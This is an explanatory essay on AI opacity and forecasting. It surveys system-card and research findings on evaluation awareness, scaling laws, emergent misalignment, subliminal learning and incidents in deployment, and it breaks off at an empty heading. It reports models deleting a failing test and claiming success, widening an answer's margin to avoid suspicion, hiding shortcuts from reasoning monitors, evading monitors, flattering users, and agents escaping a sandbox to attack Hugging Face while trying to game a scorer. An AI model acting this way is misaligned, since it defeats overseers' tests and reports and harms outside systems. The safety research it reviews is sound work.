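If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, developers can weaken that suspicion and run the tests again. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, describes how the company did this. The researchers gave the model pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" or an AI simply having a conversation. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, for both prompts and subtracted the second set from the first. The resulting list of differences served as a rough pattern for "this is a test".

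During the behavioural tests, the researchers subtracted a small multiple of that pattern from the activations at every layer. They kept it to about a tenth of the activations' usual size because stronger changes began to garble the output. They tried four such patterns. Because any interference might change a model's behaviour, they also tried control patterns from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

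Only the pattern from the testing and conversation prompts made much difference. It reduced the model's written remarks about being in a test and moderately increased its bad behaviour, to a rate above the normal rates for two other Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but below that of Sonnet 4.5. The effect varied by type of behaviour.

| Behaviour tested in Opus 4.6 | Effect of suppressing the test pattern |
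|---|---|
| Helping a user with something harmful | Among the largest increases |
| Obeying harmful standing instructions | Among the largest increases |
| Protecting itself, seeking power, or deceiving users unprompted | Smaller increases |
| Blackmail, framing someone for a crime, or sabotaging research | Stayed near zero |
| Misleading a user when told to, or flattering one | Stayed near zero |
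| Answering questions on laboratory biology | No significant change |

Developers used the biology questions to check for sandbagging. If the model had been hiding its knowledge because it suspected it was being tested, its score should have risen.

Anthropic gives two explanations for the increases, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them. The model may be more likely to help with misuse in real use than ordinary tests suggest. Or checking for signs of a test may be part of how the model detects suspicious requests, in which case suppressing it removed a safeguard that would also work in real use.

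The near-zero rate of blackmail is encouraging, because Sonnet 4.5 sometimes threatened blackmail when researchers suppressed similar patterns. But the suppression was incomplete. Although the model had almost stopped writing about tests, the researchers used a tool that describes activations in words and still found unspoken signs of evaluation awareness in a fairly large share of the blackmail transcripts. They may have overestimated that share, because they counted a transcript if any of 50 sampled descriptions suggested a test. If each description had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, about 64% of transcripts would be counted by chance alone.

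Anthropic repeated the experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview and found a similar pattern. Cooperation with misuse rose most, and deception rose only slightly. Even with its suspicion suppressed, the model behaved better on average than Opus 4.6 normally did.

### What Mythos Preview did not write down

The Mythos Preview card also compares what early versions of the model wrote with their activations. In one training task, the model had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test. The model deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one, and then reported success without mentioning the deletion. It never wrote about how its work would be graded, but the tool that puts activations into words produced descriptions about a grader at roughly 10% of the tokens, including a worry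 about a penalty for deleting tests.

Internal evidence can also count in a model's favour. In another session, the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran too broad a search, and the answer appeared. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Features related to cheating became active after it saw the answer. It then submitted the answer with a deliberately widened margin of error, and features related to avoiding suspicion became active too. An inspector could have caught this from the written reasoning alone, because the model wrote that its margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

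The tool that produced these readings can invent details, so the researchers trusted it mainly when the same idea appeared at many tokens. In the deleted-test case, a sparse autoencoder showed a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for graders, perhaps because it was too small to have learned one. The researchers also did not test whether the model's unspoken attention to a grader affected its behavior.

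A feature's label can also mislead inspectors about its effect. When the researchers strongly amplified a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model searched for forbidden passwords less often, because it more often recognised the danger and refused. Amplifying patterns for feeling peaceful or relaxed made destructive actions more likely, apparently because the model deliberated less. An inspector who treated every alarming label as a sign of bad intent would sometimes have misjudged the model.

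In June, Anthropic extended the method in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. These are two versions of one model, and Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general release. The model's internals again indicated that it recognised some reckless actions as violations while carrying them out. The researchers also measured grader awareness in more detail and found that it increased during training and was lower in real use than in training. If a model has learned to work for a grader, its behaviour in training may be a poor guide to how it behaves when it sees no sign of one.

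### Written reasoning can become less revealing

Leading models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this text for signs of trouble. It is far easier to read than activations, but training can make it misleading.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that was meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which would have looked like a success to anyone who read only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had partly taught the model not to mention shortcuts. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

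Anthropic made a related mistake with Mythos Preview. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) discloses that a technical error let the programs that assign rewards see the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. This gave the model some incentive to make its reasoning look good to a grader, although, unlike Google's mistake, it did not specifically penalize talk of shortcuts. Anthropic does not know how much the error affected the model.

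Other signs suggest that written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. In one test, Anthropic told models to carry out a secret second task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time, compared with 26% for Opus 4.6. The June card describes Mythos 5's reasoning as denser, heavier in jargon and harder to interpret than earlier models' reasoning.

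Anthropic still defends a limited use of written reasoning, although it has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of how it reasons. It argues that a model can do only limited step-by-step thinking without writing it down, so a complicated secret plan would probably leave traces in the text. In one check, the researchers replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, and performance did not suffer, which suggests that the model was not storing hidden information in its choice of words. The argument is much weaker for simple misbehaviour, because a model needs little planning to do a task slightly worse than it could.

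### How much the internals counted in the risk argument

The Mythos Preview risk report assesses the danger that the model could sabotage safety research or corrupt the training of later models if it had bad aims. It would have the opportunity because Anthropic uses it to write code, generate data and do research. The report estimates separately how likely the model is to attempt such things and how likely an attempt is to succeed. Several kinds of evidence support the first estimate.

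| Evidence | What Anthropic concluded | Weight in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Records of training | The worst faults would probably have left signs, and the signs found were not that serious | The most important evidence about the training process |
| Design of the training tasks | The tasks did not reward seeking power in dangerous ways | Second |
| Experience with earlier models | Similar training had not produced models with dangerous, consistent hidden aims | Third, and less than in previous reports |
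| Real use inside the company | No sign of such aims in work that the model had little reason to think was a test | The main answer to evaluation awareness |
| Tests with suspicion suppressed | Little increase in the most relevant kinds of bad behaviour | Supporting evidence |

Experience with earlier models was weaker evidence about Mythos Preview because its ability increased more than it had in previous releases. Littlewood and Strigini recommended the same caution for software.

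Anthropic judged the risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", mainly based on records of what the model had done, limits on its ability to act in secret, and monitoring and security. Inspecting the model's internals provided supporting evidence. Anthropic lists six routes to serious harm and rates each protective factor as weak or moderate, but it does not list inspection of the internals as a separate factor.

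If Anthropic's Mythos Preview had dangerous tendencies that nobody had seen, either it hid them or nothing in the tests and internal use brought them out. Anthropic thinks it is unlikely that the model hid them, because it is not good enough at keeping secrets; for instance, it could not reliably protect a password during long questioning. This reasoning weakens as models improve, and a model might also deliberately do badly on such a test, although Anthropic considers that unlikely. The second possibility is harder to dismiss. Anthropic relies on the variety of its employees' work to bring out any dangerous tendency, and accepts that a new way of using the model could reveal one for the first time.

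Experiments with known faults give some idea of how reliable the evidence is. Anthropic's system for monitoring training detected about 90% of a varied set of cheating methods. When Mythos Preview had up to 50 attempts to disguise each of several cases the monitor normally caught, about 40% fell below the threshold for a serious warning. Anthropic calls this test unrealistically difficult because it does not train the model against the monitor.

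In a separate exercise, researchers trained a model to start putting bugs into code once it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. Anthropic's auditors failed to detect this model. The monitor used during ordinary operation did detect its bad behaviour, and the training monitor detected the data that had caused it. Anthropic writes that its audits caught the misaligned models in all its earlier exercises, but adds in a footnote that in one of them an automated audit identified only seven of ten odd behaviours.

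This evidence suggests that a developer can have some basis for judging an opaque model. Several partly independent checks support Anthropic's estimate, including some whose miss rates have been measured. But nobody verified the estimate by reading the model, and the estimate would have been much the same without the internal analyses.

### Which decisions the findings changed

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because ordinary tests and use had shown that the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security holes. Neither the system card nor the risk report attributes the decision to inspecting the model's internals.

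Anthropic reviewed the model for 24 hours before letting employees use it widely as an agent. About a dozen sets of checks ran in parallel, including tests that suppressed the model's suspicion that it was being tested. The review found no sign of consistent bad aims and cleared the model, but it missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only in later, monitored use. In rare cases, early versions took reckless measures to finish a task, and more rarely still, they tried to hide what they had done. This tended to happen in long working sessions, which the automated tester could not imitate well. Anthropic then added training tasks that penalised the behaviour, and it believes the final version is much improved.

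Anthropic regularly sampled training episodes and flagged those in which internal features for deception, unsafe behaviour or distress were unusually active. In one case, a bug had removed the tool for deleting files, so the model emptied the files instead, while a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active. The workaround was valid, but rewarding it might have taught the model to ignore restrictions. Researchers fixed some of the training problems they found this way. They never rewarded or punished the model for the features themselves, which avoids the risk of teaching it to hide them, as Google's penalty did with written reasoning.

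### What outsiders can check

Developers decide what to measure, which examples to include and when to publish. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan reported that Google published its safety report on that 2025 model weeks after releasing the model, and that an AI governance expert called the report "meager". Google has since published much more. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of weapons risks, and includes independent testing.

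In June, the Norwegian research centre Simula compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four of its earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because those results depend on private test methods, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. OpenAI and Google have similar practices, and Anthropic discloses more than either about comparisons with competitors and about test answers that leaked into training data.

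Simula also criticises the card for summarising bad results in reassuring terms. The UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic's executive summary omits that figure and describes the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of its recent predecessor, Opus 4.8. The figure should have been more prominent, although a sevenfold rise could mean an increase from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%. The criticism is less fair on self-harm, because the summary openly reports that the model's responses had become worse. Simula found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, so it considers the problem industry-wide.

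Even a careful reader may be unable to spot an error in a system card. In February, Anthropic reported that its reward programs had taken Opus 4.6's written reasoning into account in less than 0.01% of training episodes. In April, it disclosed that the error behind the 8% figure for Mythos Preview had also affected Opus 4.6. Outsiders did not have the training records they would have needed to discover the error.

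Outside reviewers can do more when a developer gives them access. Anthropic (2025) published a review by METR, an independent evaluator, alongside its first pilot risk report, though it removed some text from the public version. For the Mythos Preview report, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors the model's work inside Anthropic. The best human strategy escaped detection almost every time. Anthropic has fixed some of the weaknesses this exercise exposed but still relies partly on the model not knowing about the others.

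## Forecasting what models will do

Anthropic's inspectors and the teams in auditing games examined models that already existed. A developer who is about to train a new model has no model to inspect yet and must rely on a forecast. The second step of the argument from opacity is that no one can forecast everything a model can do. This step needs its own evidence, because opacity does not always make a model unpredictable.

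| | People can predict its behaviour | People cannot predict its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **People can read it** | A short scoring formula | The Game of Life |
| **People cannot read it** | A frozen image classifier on familiar kinds of picture | A new general-purpose model |

A doctor who adds one point for each of five risk factors can read the whole rule and work out any patient's score. The Game of Life has equally simple rules. Each square on a grid is alive or dead. A live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes to life if exactly three are. Yet one starting pattern of five live squares keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles, which people discovered by running it. No shortcut can work for every pattern, because patterns in the game can carry out any computation, so a method that predicted the fate of them all would solve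 the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable.

An image classifier's error rate can be predictable even if nobody can explain how its millions of weights distinguish a husky from a wolf. If its weights no longer change and it mislabels 3% of a large random sample of photographs, it will mislabel about 3% of further photographs from the same source.

Researchers could therefore use interpretability to understand how a general-purpose model works and still be unable to predict what it will do. Predictability is a matter of degree, though, and developers can forecast some things about a new model very well.

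### What scaling laws forecast

The most reliable forecasts concern a model's loss, its error in predicting text. A scaling law relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of training data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which in simpler letters is

loss = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ

Here p is the number of parameters, d is the amount of data, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large p and d became. Researchers train a series of small models and choose A, B, a and b to fit the results. Suppose a is 0.3 and the term A/pᵃ is 0.40 for a small model. Ten times as many parameters would halve that term to 0.20, and a hundred times as many would reduce it to 0.10. This lets a developer estimate the loss of a large model before paying to train it.

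This method requires care. The two most influential studies disagreed about whether developers should increase parameters faster than data, and as a result some early language models were trained on too little data. Lourie and colleagues found that the main source of error in small experiments is poor choice of training settings, such as the step size. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings for each model size, they could see no scaling law. With 256 combinations, they fitted a law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, and it proved accurate when tested on a model of 268 million. They still warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate further.

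A forecast of a model's loss does not show what the model will be able to do, because the loss is an average. The same improvement could come from better grammar or from a new skill at finding security holes. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. On other tasks, models improve suddenly, get worse as they grow, or get worse and then better.

Some newer results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy on twelve popular benchmarks follows a simple curve if developers keep the ratio of data to parameters fixed. Its 130 experiments included models of up to 17 billion parameters. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Hu, Pan and colleagues trained a neural network to extrapolate the progress of other networks. The forecasting network is itself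 opaque, but its predictions of accuracy on 66 tasks were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve with a readable formula.

These methods work only for abilities that somebody is already measuring. They also work best when models differ only in scale, but companies put their models through a great deal of further training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points to recent studies in which such training made models with similar computing budgets perform very differently.

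Models trained on the same data to the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design, so a developer can learn about one model from another with the same loss. This helps only a little in forecasting what the most advanced models will do, because their developers are trying to reach a loss that no earlier model has reached.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

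In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models, and that further scaling might produce more of them. This was alarming for people worried about dangerous abilities.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. For example, suppose six models, from smallest to largest, attempt a sum with a ten-digit answer, and for any one model, each digit has the same independent chance of being right.

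| Model | Chance that a digit is right | Average number of right digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 5 | 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 6 | 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

A researcher who gives credit only for complete answers sees almost no ability in the first three models and then a steep rise, even though the same answers show steady progress when scored digit by digit.

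The same thing can happen in multi-step reasoning. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models. Scores stayed near zero until the models' training computation reached about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and then rose sharply. But the last step in one group of questions was simple division, which small models can do. The paper suggests that small models failed mostly because mistakes accumulated over the earlier steps.

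Quanta Magazine reported at the time that not everyone was persuaded. One difficulty is that partial credit may not measure what people care about. If the right answer is 3,721, a model that writes 8,721 has only one wrong digit but is off by 5,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examined a task in which models unscramble words. Closeness to the right answer, measured by the number of changes needed to correct the model's answer, was a poor guide to whether models got the word right.

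Some jumps also remain when the metric is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored multiple-choice tests by the probability a model gave to the correct option, a measure that can rise smoothly. Performance still began to improve only after the loss had fallen below a certain point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models trained to add in runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. On sums longer than those in training, the models split into a better and a worse cluster, even on a continuous metric. For an ability like that, a forecast based only on size and data could at best give a probability.

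Schaeffer and his colleagues weakened the case for sudden leaps more than the case for unpredictability. In the arithmetic example, a forecaster who expects the next model to get 90% of digits right would predict that it gets 35% of complete answers right. If it gets 95% of digits right instead, it will get 60% of complete answers right. The forecaster also needs to know in advance which smooth measure to follow, and researchers often look for one only after they have seen the jump.

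### How well people have forecast recent progress

People can also forecast AI progress by judgement, combining trends with what they know about companies' plans. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of such forecasts, including his own, with what happened. An earlier survey, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, had a better result. It covers 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, who made predictions for the end of 2025.

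| What they forecast | Who | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Median of the 421 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software), end of 2025 | Median of the 421 | 88% | 80.9% |
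| Cybench (hacking competitions), end of 2025 | Median of the 421 | 62% | 82% |

Todd was more optimistic about AI's abilities than most forecasters on both of his benchmarks, but his forecasts were still far too low. He gives two reasons. He did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure between the old trend and the new one. He also did not appreciate that on these curves a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Low scores hide steady progress in much the same way in the arithmetic example.

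AI appears to have progressed in mathematics much faster than most forecasters expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027.

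The 421 forecasters predicted most benchmark results well, but two of their larger mistakes concerned dangerous skills. They underestimated models' hacking performance by 20 percentage points. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Events with a 30% chance often happen, so that forecast alone is weak evidence of a mistake. But Epoch AI also read the forecasters' reasons and found that they had not expected models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training.

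Todd finds that leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and most forecasters rightly expected little effect on employment or economic output so far. Recent progress could therefore have been foreseen, but no developer or regulator knew beforehand whose forecast to use. Superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. A safety plan based on the typical forecast would have been more than a year late for some abilities.

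### Bad code and bad character

A developer also needs to forecast a model's dispositions, meaning what it will be inclined to do, and intuition can fail badly at this. In work first reported in 2025, with a later version in 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a narrow set of 6,000 examples. Each example was a request for programming help followed by code with a security hole and no warning about it. When the researchers then asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or talked of taking over the world, although nothing of the kind appeared in the examples. They called this emergent misalignment.

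The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had registered in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the fairer estimate.

The original experiment had two controls. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code alone was not the cause. A model fine-tuned on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes apparently did not become misaligned either. It seemed to matter whether the examples showed an assistant deceiving somebody.

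An OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), soon found the effect outside programming. The researchers trained models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice produced misalignment, while the matching sets of good advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

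But when Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, only two became misaligned both times, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. A developer who had first fine-tuned a small model on the insecure code would probably have seen nothing wrong. However, in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) produced misalignment in models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with different data, which consisted of bad examples of advice, tutoring and other tasks. The misalignment spread more to new questions that called for the same task than to questions on the same topic.

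### How far the internals explained it

Interpretability helped a good deal after the surprise. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most and amplified each in the original model. Ten had an especially strong effect on misbehaviour. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active in ordinary text when a morally dubious character was speaking. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

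A possible explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in its first training, and strengthening a bad one is an easy way to get better at giving bad answers. Doing so would also strengthen that character's other habits.

The evidence for this is strong because the researchers changed the feature and saw the behaviour change. However, they already knew which misbehaviour to look for, and they selected the features using questions that brought it out. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an unknown fault after longer and more varied training would be harder to find.

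Once researchers know about such a feature, they can use it as a warning. In experiments that mixed good and bad examples, the toxic persona feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the examples were bad. Tests of behaviour detected no misalignment until the share of bad examples reached between 25% and 75%, depending on the subject.

A model's internals may even contain some information about how later fine-tuning will affect it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning and could use them to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Predicting where misalignment will appear in a model already known to develop it is easier than predicting that a model will become misaligned.

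The repair was less complete than it first seemed. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misaligned answers. But in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), some models later trained on 10,000 examples of good behaviour still misbehaved when a question resembled the original training. Mixing good examples with bad ones had a similar result. GPT-4o trained on a mix containing 20% insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers told it to format them as a Python program.

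In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were good recipes without fish. The model responded safely to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues also revisited the control in which users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. A later model, GPT-4.1, misbehaved after that training too, if the test questions mentioned education. The original researchers had missed this because they had not tested such questions.

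### Preferences hidden in numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported another unexpected effect, which they called subliminal learning. Developers commonly use one model, the teacher, to produce training examples for another, the student. In the usual experiment, researchers instruct the teacher to love owls, ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else. They then train a student that started as a copy of the same model on the lists, without showing it the instruction about owls. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often answers "owl".

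Students can pick up harmful traits in the same way as harmless preferences. Askin and colleagues recount that the original researchers also used misaligned teachers, whose students became misaligned after training on the teachers' numbers, code or written reasoning. A developer who searched such data for harmful content would have found nothing to remove.

The effect is real but inconsistent. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reproduced it in a model of about 7 billion parameters and ruled out fine-tuning itself as the source of the preference. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a student's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at one setting, but the same student named wolves only 12.9% of the time without the standard instruction that had accompanied its training.

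Nief and colleagues attributed the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They trained student models on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student with the smallest possible add-on named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. But training all the weights also transmitted the preference when they used far more data. Penalties that keep a student close to its starting point also strengthened the effect.

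Feng and his colleagues had reason to expect the opposite. Developers use such limits to stop fine-tuning from changing a model too much, and other researchers had found that one kind of penalty helps confine emergent misalignment to the subject of the training. So a precaution against one side effect of fine-tuning may make another worse.

Researchers have explained subliminal learning less well than emergent misalignment. One theory is that making a model more likely to write "owl" also makes it more likely to write certain unrelated numbers. Another traces the effect to rare points in the number lists where teachers with different preferences would have continued differently. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one family of models and 1.3 times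 as strong in another, which suggests that transfer depends partly on accidental features of the weights that have no meaning to a human reader.

Developers can still look for the hidden preference before they train on the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a method based on the idea that, in theory, the instruction the teacher received makes the lists more probable than any other instruction does. The program first puts a block of numbers where the instruction would go and adjusts them to make the lists as probable as possible. It then prompts the model to put that block into words and keeps the sentences that fit the lists best. The resulting instruction named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 7 of 20 for the best earlier method.

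The program also found the preference in data that had not affected the student. It can therefore detect a risk without showing whether training will pass the preference on. It was less reliable when the researchers had created the preference by altering the teacher's activations.

### When to check a model

Interpretability addresses opacity better than it addresses unpredictability. A perfect reading of the cat-loving teacher model would reveal its preference for cats, but not whether a student model will acquire it, because that depends on how somebody later trains the student. Likewise, understanding every weight in today's best model would not be enough to predict what a model with ten times the computation will be able to do.

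The two problems also call for checks at different times. If nobody knows what a finished model has learned, its developer should inspect it before release. That inspection can come too late if training has produced something nobody expected, because companies often use models internally before releasing them. Developers therefore also have reason to check before and during training.

Before training, developers can examine the data and the models that produced it. Askin and colleagues conclude that a student model's safety depends on whether the teacher model is aligned, as well as on what the data contain. Developers can also prepare safeguards for abilities well above the typical forecast, because such forecasts have often been too low.

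During training, developers can save copies of the model and test each one. When Schreiber and Goldstein did this with models trained on insecure code, they found that the models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In one run of 40 steps, the largest model had learned 93% of the task by step 8 and was not yet measurably misaligned. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned.

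Schreiber and Goldstein knew which fault to test for because other people had already found it by accident. Their tests might also have missed misalignment that appears only when a question resembles the training data. Checks during training give a developer more chances to notice unexpected behavior and make it cheaper to stop, but they still work only if someone asks a question that brings out the behavior.

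## The record of models in operation

Once a model is in use, millions of people try it in situations that no tester considered. In a few cases harm followed good test results, and in an enormous amount of use nothing serious happened.

### An update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* states that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered its users and agreed with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

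OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing a new version of its model. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. It released the new version because of the good test results and user reactions, despite the testers' unease.

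Public use exposed the fault within two days. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI thinks the problem came from combining several training changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial with users relied partly on the same ratings, so flattery could have improved the model's results in a trial that might otherwise have exposed it.

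Since then, OpenAI has added sycophancy tests. It has also promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if user ratings are good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' impressions.

The GPT-4o tests gave little assurance about flattery because none measured it. Testers could have found this fault without examining the network's internals, by showing the model a hundred bad ideas and counting how often it praised them. The episode also shows that public use can be a good way to reveal faults that are common and easy to see. OpenAI could reverse the update quickly because the model ran on its own servers.

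### Intrusions during security tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could attack software. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it ran the tests with certain safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The models escaped that environment and broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

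OpenAI let outside researchers study part of what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, or copies of the models working on separate tasks, had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of an oversight by the test's designers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the automated scorer to reject such answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

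Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI discovered its own agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face only after an internal alert on 19 July. The attack had peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face had disclosed it on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes an earlier sign, that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings.

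OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. In August the company found a fourth, from January. Each time, Claude was taking part in a hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet access, but the test environment was connected by mistake. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises knew about the connection. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach before its July announcement had not noticed the intrusions.

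Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access, rather than connected by mistake, and took unauthorised actions. CNN and The Indian Express report that Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, including three companies in Google's case.

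### Anthropic changes its explanation

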